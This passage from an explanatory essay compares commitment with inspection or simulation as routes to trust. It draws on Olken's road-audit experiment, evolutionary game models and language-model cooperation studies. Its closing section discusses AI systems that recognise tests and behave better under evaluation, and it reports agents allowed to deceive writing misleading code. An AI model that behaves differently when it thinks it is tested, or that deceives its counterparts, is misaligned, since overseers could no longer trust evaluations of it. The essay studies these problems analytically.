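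The agency had to make its promise believable. It confirmed the audit in a letter about two months later and audited one village in each chosen subdistrict during construction. It then wrote to all the chosen villages again to say that auditors would come once the roads were finished. The auditors read their findings aloud at open village meetings. Prosecution was possible but rare, so officials had more reason to fear being shamed in public, having to return the money or losing the next election.

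To measure theft, Olken sent his own engineers to every village, whether or not it expected an audit. They dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained, and he used other surveys to find local prices and the wages workers had received. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. Some sand and gravel is lost even when nobody steals, so he built four short test roads to estimate those losses.

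In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected to be audited with certainty, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain. When Olken compared only villages within the same district and at the same stage of the funding programme, the difference shrank to 4.8 points and could have been due to chance. When he included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, it was about nine points whichever method he used. He concludes that audits reduced missing spending by about eight points.

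Most of the reduction seems to have come from the promise to inspect rather than the inspections themselves. The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, when most villages hadn't yet seen an auditor. Olken found no significant difference between these villages and those auditors had already visited. Alice's commitment to simulate works the same way, since it makes Bob honest before she has checked anything.

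However, the experiment has only two groups, which differ both in how often the agency inspects and in what it has announced, so it can't show how much an announcement adds when the inspection rate stays the same. An audit could affect the village teams while they were building only if they expected it, so a secret plan to audit every project would have done little to prevent theft.

Promising to inspect isn't always the best policy either. In *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, Leshem and Tabbach study an authority whose enforcement can also repair the harm from an offence. Such an authority may do better to wait and match its enforcement to the number of offences than to commit in advance. This could matter for the road projects, because officials sometimes have to pay back stolen money after an audit.

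### Why certain audits didn't stop theft

Almost a fifth of the spending was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited. One reason is that audits didn't reliably lead to punishment. Auditors found at least one problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were breaches of procedure, which are suspicious but don't prove theft. In 38% of villages, for instance, officials hadn't followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and in 17% they lacked receipts.

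The auditors' ratings of a village's paperwork matched the missing spending measured by Olken's engineers fairly well. A rating that was better by one standard deviation went with 5.5 percentage points less missing spending. The auditors therefore weren't simply careless or corrupt. They could tell where money was likely to be missing, but usually couldn't prove it.

Alice doesn't need proof, because she can leave before Bob gets any money. The village teams already had some or all of the money when the auditors arrived, so an audit could deter them only through what might happen afterwards. Olken's results are therefore evidence about committing to inspect and punish, not about predicting what somebody will do in order to decide whether to trust them.

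The size of the punishment seems to matter. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within the next two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending would be missing in these villages if they were audited. He suggests that audits and punishments may be complements, each making the other more valuable. In Alice's terms, a contract that penalises theft is worth more if somebody is likely to discover the theft.

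Officials may also have replaced one form of corruption with another. The auditors checked accounts and inspected the roads, but they didn't check who had been given work. In villages that expected an audit, project officials' relatives were more likely to get jobs on the project. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence of such a switch, but notes that officials might have hired relatives because they worked harder or had better skills. Kovařík and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a simulation reveals everything Bob does.

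### What the audits cost, and who should look

An audit cost $335 per village, including the auditors' pay, and villagers spent another $31 worth of time at extra meetings. The threat of an audit reduced theft by about $468 per village, more than these combined costs. Olken's fuller estimate also includes the economic cost of raising taxes and the benefits of a longer-lasting road. It gives a net gain of about $245 per village, but it assumes that each dollar of stolen materials reduces the road's future benefits by $3.41.

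Auditing fewer villages might be even better value. The cost is roughly proportional to the number of audits, but the effect on theft may not be. Olken suggests that a 50% or even a 25% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit. Bob switches from theft to honesty at a single rate of simulation, but villages presumably differ in how tempted they are and how much they fear punishment, so theft would probably fall more gradually. An experiment that compares only 4% with 100% can't show how much theft there would be at rates in between.

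Olken also tested whether villagers could do the inspecting. Village teams had to explain their spending at three public meetings. These usually attracted only 30 to 50 people, most of them from the village elite. In some villages, he sent out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, a drop that could have been due to chance.

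The invitations did reduce missing spending on wages, by between 14 and 22 percentage points, but missing spending on materials hardly changed. Workers who spoke up could recover their own wages, whereas recovering materials would make the road thicker for everybody, including people who had stayed at home. Olken presents evidence that villagers knew at least as much about missing materials as about missing wages, so ignorance doesn't seem to explain the difference. Alice keeps the whole benefit of her own simulation, but if a thousand customers could each pay to test Bob's program, each might leave the job to somebody else.

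The effect of monitoring also depended on who controlled it. In some villages, Olken attached anonymous comment forms to the invitations. Theft fell by five to nine percentage points, depending on the method, when schools distributed the forms, but not when neighbourhood heads did. The forms that came back through neighbourhood heads were more favourable to the project, even though more money was missing in those villages. Olken suspects the heads had given them mainly to people who already supported the project. Similarly, Alice shouldn't let Bob choose who tests his program.

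### Offering people both tools

No experiment seems to have let people buy both commitment and observation, so nobody has directly measured whether people treat the two as substitutes. Chlass and Miettinen address part of the question with an experiment in which people can revoke their commitments at a cost. Varying that cost is much like varying commitment power, but a full test would also need to let the other player pay to observe.

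The savings game, played for smaller sums, could provide such a test. Some pairs would play with neither tool, some with simulation alone, some with commitment alone and some with both. In theory, Alice should stop paying to simulate Bob once she can see that he has bound himself to cooperate. If people kept paying to check partners who had bound themselves, commitment would save them less than the theory predicts.

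## Experiments with software agents: evolving populations and language models

Software agents can play thousands of games under conditions a researcher fully controls. In evolutionary models, each agent follows a fixed strategy, and agents tend to copy strategies that earn more. In newer experiments, researchers give the rules of a game to a large language model, a neural network trained on text, and have it choose the moves.

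### Predict first, and commit only when unsure

In *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (2015), Han, Santos and colleagues tested both tools, intention recognition and commitment, in a population of 100 simulated players. The players meet in pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so each gets 3 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. Before the game, a player can propose a commitment to cooperate. The proposer pays a fee to arrange it, and anyone who accepts and then defects must compensate the partner.

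| Strategy | What the player does |
|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | always cooperates |
| **Defector** | always defects |
| **Proposer** | always proposes a commitment, cooperates if the partner accepts and otherwise refuses to play |
| **Predictor** | predicts what the partner will do, acts on the prediction if confident enough, and otherwise behaves like a proposer |
| **Fake** | accepts a commitment, then defects and pays the compensation |
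| **Free-rider** | cooperates if somebody else pays for a commitment, and otherwise defects |

Proposers have two weaknesses. A free-rider who meets a proposer gets 3, while the proposer gets 3 minus the fee, so free-riders spread if the fee is high. A fake who meets a proposer gets 4 minus the compensation, so if the compensation is below 1, breaking the promise earns more than the 3 from keeping it. The compensation therefore works like commitment power, and the fee works like the binding cost *k*.

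Prediction reduces free-riders' payoffs because a predictor who correctly foresees that a free-rider will defect also defects, and the free-rider gets nothing. In one case that Han and colleagues examine, predictors rely on a prediction when their confidence exceeds 0.28, and the chance that a prediction is correct equals their confidence in it. Confidence is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so predictors rely on predictions in 72% of their games and are right in 64% of those. By the same arithmetic, a free-rider gets about 1.9 on average from a predictor, compared with 3 from a proposer.

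Predictors became the most common type over a wide range of confidence thresholds. If the threshold was too low, they trusted poor predictions and free-riders took over. If it was too high, they reduced their payoff by arranging commitments they didn't need. An intermediate threshold worked best, so combining prediction with commitment beat both constant commitment and prediction alone. However, free-riders also won when players trusted predictions more than their accuracy justified. When predictions were accurate enough, players did quite well without any commitments.

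Adding predictors to the population raised cooperation most when the cost of commitment was high or the compensation was low. Prediction and commitment therefore look more like substitutes than complements, even though players do best with both. A player who is confident in a prediction relies on it instead of a commitment in that game.

Han and colleagues also found that when the fee for a commitment is higher, players should require less confidence before skipping it. For example, suppose that in the savings game Alice has to pay *k* to bind Bob, and that she already believes, without having paid for the information, that he is honest with probability *h*. Trusting him without a commitment is worth 125*h* − 100 to her and binding him is worth 25 − *k*, so she should skip the commitment if *h* is above 1 − *k*/125. That threshold is 94.4% when *k* is 7 and 84% when *k* is 20.

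Alice needs far more confidence than the simulated players because she loses 100 if she makes a mistake. They lose only 1 by cooperating with a defector and gain 3 by cooperating with a cooperator. A success rate of 64% is good enough for them but would lead to heavy losses for her.

The model also favours prediction in two ways. Predicting carries no fee, and because a predictor takes time to think, a proposer always proposes first and pays the fee. But the model also makes predictors less accurate than they need to be. When confidence is 0.3, for example, the prediction is right only 30% of the time, although a random guess between the two possibilities would be right half the time.

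*When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, a later paper, uses a model to show another benefit of prediction. If proposers don't know who will accept a commitment, they need an alliance with players who accept but never propose, because neither group can isolate defectors alone. Proposers can establish themselves without this help if they know everyone's intentions beforehand.

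### Paying for a promise when players can leave

Unlike Alice, who can always walk out, players in most evolutionary models of commitment have to play. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, let players leave. If both players cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. If either player leaves, both get an exit payoff between 0 and 1.

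Before the game, each player decides whether to accept a joint commitment. If both accept, each pays a fee and can then cooperate, defect or leave. Nothing penalises a broken promise, so the commitment does not remove the incentive to defect.

The option to leave made players slightly more willing to accept the commitment, but it didn't make them cooperate. Cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as the commitment had even a small fee. Most players left instead, and they left more often when the exit payoff was higher.

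Song and Han then added a reward for keeping the commitment. Under a strict rule, only players who committed and cooperated received it. When the exit payoff was 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to move the population from widespread defection to widespread cooperation, even when the commitment fee was high.

This reward is smaller than the 1 that a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating, whatever the partner does. A perfectly rational player would need a reward of at least 1 to cooperate. A smaller one probably works here because players who commit and then defect do badly when they meet each other. They pay the fee and get nothing for it, so players who never commit can replace them, and players who cooperate only under a commitment can then spread.

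More cooperation didn't always leave the population better off. If everyone commits and cooperates, each player gets 1 minus the fee. This excludes the reward, because the institution loses as much from it as the player gains. If everyone leaves, each player gets the exit payoff. Commitment is therefore worth its fee only if the fee is less than 1 minus the exit payoff. When the exit payoff is 0.9, a fee of 0.1 cancels the whole gain from cooperation.

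Song and Han also tried a flexible rule, which rewards committed players for leaving as well as for cooperating. It produced less cooperation than the strict rule, because players could commit, collect the reward and leave without taking any risk. But it sometimes produced higher total payoffs, mainly when the exit payoff was high and the reward was 0.5 or less. When the commitment fee rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the strict rule did better over a wider range. So when a deal is barely better than no deal, a commitment that forces people into it can be worse than one that lets them leave.

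### Language models with contracts, mediators and records

Unlike the players in evolutionary models, language models can, at least in principle, invent a strategy that the researcher left out. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models cooperate under several arrangements that should, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players.

The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with written reasoning and one without. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and a traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. In the trust game, both players get 10 if the first invests and the second shares the returns. If the second keeps everything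 instead, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20.

Two of the arrangements rely on commitment. Under a contract, agents agree to payments that depend on what each of them does. Under mediation, each agent can delegate its decision to a mediator, whose plan is public and can depend on who else has delegated. Each agent proposes a contract or a mediator, and the agents vote on the proposals. They then play under the winning proposal, although each can reject the contract or choose not to delegate.

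The other arrangements rely on players observing past behaviour. With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and can see the last three rounds. With reputation, players change partners each round and see a new partner's recent record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's previous partners.

Tewolde and colleagues played every possible match-up three times, which required more than 50,000 decisions. They also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

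| Arrangement | All six agents equally common | After users switch to more successful models |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% | not calculated |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 23% | not calculated |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Without any arrangement, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. All the arrangements helped, but by very different amounts, even though Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediation, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation between rational players. But bad equilibria also remain, as with Alice's decision to walk out, and the proof doesn't show which equilibrium the players will reach.

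Commitment did better than observation in the mixed population, partly because one good proposal can help everyone. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval between 70% and 90% of the time, so a weaker model could accept a contract that a stronger one had written. With repetition, each agent has to work out for itself how to reward and punish the others. Commitment's advantage almost disappeared once the less successful models had dropped out.

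More information about a partner's past didn't clearly increase cooperation. Agents cooperated less when they could also see the records of earlier partners, although the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the results. In the reputation games, agents also cooperated more when records were shorter. Oddly, they were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with a newcomer who had no record. Observation is useful only if the observer responds sensibly, which game theorists usually assume.

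The experiment shows what commitment can achieve when it is free and perfectly enforced. In the mixed population, contracts achieved 21 percentage points more of the possible gain than repetition. If the agents' behaviour stayed the same, a contract that cost more than about a fifth of the gain from cooperation would do worse than repetition. Among the more successful models, almost any fee would make repetition the better choice. But repetition isn't available for a single deal like Alice's.

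### Contracts that models negotiate themselves

A contract is hardest to write when people have to do different things at different times. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a board game to study this problem. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each remaining chip is worth 5.

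In the main version, players can promise to pay for each other's moves later. These promises aren't binding, so a player whose partner has already helped can save 5 points by refusing to help in return, much as Bob can keep Alice's money once he has it.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. Without contracts, they broke 32% of their promises on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and the smaller of two Qwen models broke 94%.

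Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In the most successful version, another language model turned the agreement into a short piece of structured data listing who would pay for which squares. Both players had to approve it, and the game then made the payments automatically. A player who didn't have enough chips to pay lost all their points.

With this kind of contract, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the 140-point maximum, a gain of about 17 points per game. A fee larger than that would leave the pair worse off than without the contract, assuming the fee didn't change how they played.

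In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a model acting as judge decided at each move whether the contract covered it. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 46% of games with these contracts, compared with 61% without any contract and 79% with structured contracts.

Both versions of the contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few for both players to finish. Players with ordinary-language contracts then made fewer of the extra trades they needed. When they refused a trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with structured contracts. They seem to have relied too much on an agreement that didn't cover everything. A weak commitment can therefore be worse than none if it stops people from looking for other solutions.

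On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone but the other needed help. Structured contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% on these boards and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. So if the contract had a fee, the weaker player would have to offer to pay it, as Alice might offer to pay Bob's lawyer.

Models accepted contracts 86% of the time on average, but Haiku 4.5, which almost never broke a promise, accepted them only 67% of the time. In theory a contract adds less for players who can already trust each other, but one model is too little evidence that this was the reason. Most of the results also come from a single run per board, and each model played only against a copy of itself, so none faced a partner that behaved very differently.

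### Models that read each other's programs

Program games assume that players can understand each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can do this. They collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They then asked models to predict from each program's code whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

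The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time even after the researchers removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84%. All the models were less accurate at predicting programs with random choices, which fits the problems randomisation causes Alice.

These figures are close to the 85.7% accuracy (six times in seven) that a signal needs to keep Bob honest in the savings game. If Alice always follows a prediction that is right 88% of the time, honesty earns him 22 and dishonesty 18. At 84%, honesty earns him 21 and dishonesty 24. The best score in the test would therefore be just enough to keep him honest, and slightly disguising the code could push accuracy below the level needed. Bob would also have a reason to write code that misleads Alice, whereas nobody wrote the programs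 in the test to fool a language model.

In a second experiment, copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. A match had ten stages, and in each stage the two programs played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game. Before writing a new program, each copy could read the one its opponent had used in the previous stage. The programs could also read each other's code while they played.

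Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff. Others were also told not to deceive or exploit their opponent, and a third group was allowed to deceive. The third group often tried to exploit weaknesses in the other program, and only its agents regularly wrote code meant to mislead. Even so, they didn't score much higher than their opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which type would spread if more successful types became more common. In the coin game, the pure payoff maximisers took over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. Transparency made cooperation possible there but, as in the theory, didn't guarantee it.

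The programs read their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents had probably found an easier way to use the same information, since they could study the opponent's last program between stages and then write a new one that responded only to the opponent's moves. Reading was free, so the cost of simulation doesn't explain the decline.

Reading code in this way shows what a program will do, but not what the language model that wrote it will do next. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain that a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret. They therefore have agents express their strategies as ordinary code, which a language model can read and respond to. This would work for Alice only if Bob's assistant had to follow the code she had read. If the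 assistant were a language model making its own decisions, she would have to test it instead.

### What the experiments charge for

To find out how cost decides between simulation and commitment, an experiment has to make players pay for both. None of these studies does.

| Study | Cost of predicting or reading | Cost of committing |
|---|---|---|
| **Han and colleagues** | free | a fee, which the researchers vary |
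| **Song and Han** | players can't predict | a fee, which the researchers vary |
| **Tewolde and colleagues** | past actions are free to see | free |
| **Wyse and colleagues** | players can't inspect their partner | free |
| **Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner** | free | free |

The researchers pay to run the language models. The agents' scores don't fall when they think for longer or read more code, so the agents have no reason to economise. Wyse and colleagues leave the cost of forming contracts to future work, and Tewolde and colleagues do the same for games in which players read each other's programs.

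The savings game would be easy to run with language models, because Alice's agent could pay to run a real copy of Bob's. Researchers could vary the prices of simulation and commitment to check whether agents simulate equally often at every fee, as the theory predicts, and whether they choose the cheaper tool or keep paying for both.

### When a system recognises a test

The theory assumes that Bob's assistant can't recognise a simulation, but a capable AI system might notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests must allow for this possibility to remain informative about how an AI system behaves in real use. They draw partly on examples from existing systems.

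In the savings game, this kind of error can count as part of the simulation cost. Suppose that a dishonest assistant passes Alice's test with probability *t*, because it recognises the test and behaves well. A simulation then catches only a share 1 − *t* of dishonest assistants, so Alice is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when

100(1 − *t*)*q* = *c*,

where *q* is again the probability that Bob defects. This is the same condition as before, except that the cost is now *c*/(1 − *t*) instead of *c*. If one dishonest assistant in ten passes, a fee of 7 has the same effect as an exact simulation that costs 7.8. Alice's payoff falls from 16.25 to about 15.3, and she has to simulate 93% of the time instead of 83% to keep Bob indifferent.

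A lower fee can make up for a few mistakes in this way, but not once *t* is above the limit of one sixth.

Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. Knowing how often a system recognises tests isn't enough to work out *t*, because recognising a test might not change the system's behaviour. If a dishonest assistant recognises half of all tests but changes its behaviour in only 30% of those, it passes 15% of the time, which is just low enough for Alice. If it recognises only a quarter of tests but changes its behaviour in all of those, it passes 25% of the time, which is too often. Counting how often a system mentions being tested could also underestimate how often it recognises tests, because mentioning a test wouldn't help the system pass it.

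When Kovařík and colleagues introduced simulation games, they expected accurate simulation to become harder as AI agents became more capable. But the falling price of computation makes it easier. Alice's $7,000 pays for a programmer, and a language model might do much of that work for far less. More computation can also improve accuracy. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test of code reading, the small model Mistral Small was right only 40% of the time when it answered immediately, and 80% when it reasoned in writing first.

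Cheaper computation also lets Alice run more tests, but how much this helps depends on why the assistant passes. Suppose a dishonest assistant has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, it passes three tests in a row only one time in eight, which is low enough to keep Bob honest. But if it recognises something common to every test, such as an obviously fake bank account, it will pass either all of them or none. It then still gets through half the time, however many tests Alice runs.

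To catch such an assistant, Alice needs a more realistic test, which someone has to build. A more capable assistant may notice smaller differences from reality, so the cost of building tests could rise even as each run gets cheaper, though better tools might lower it. The conjecture therefore seems most plausible for systems that understand their situation and have something to gain by passing. For simple programs, cheaper computation should make simulation cheaper and more accurate.

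Alice can also make up for an unreliable test with a commitment. *evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* argues that testing is much more useful when combined with tools such as penalties and commitments. Suppose that 30% of dishonest assistants pass her test. Even if she has committed to simulating every time, Bob earns 45 on average by defecting and 25 by cooperating, so he defects. If he signs a contract that makes him pay a court 70 if he robs her, defecting earns him 0.3 × (150 − 70) = 24 on average, so he does better by cooperating. Without the test, the penalty would have to be at least 125.
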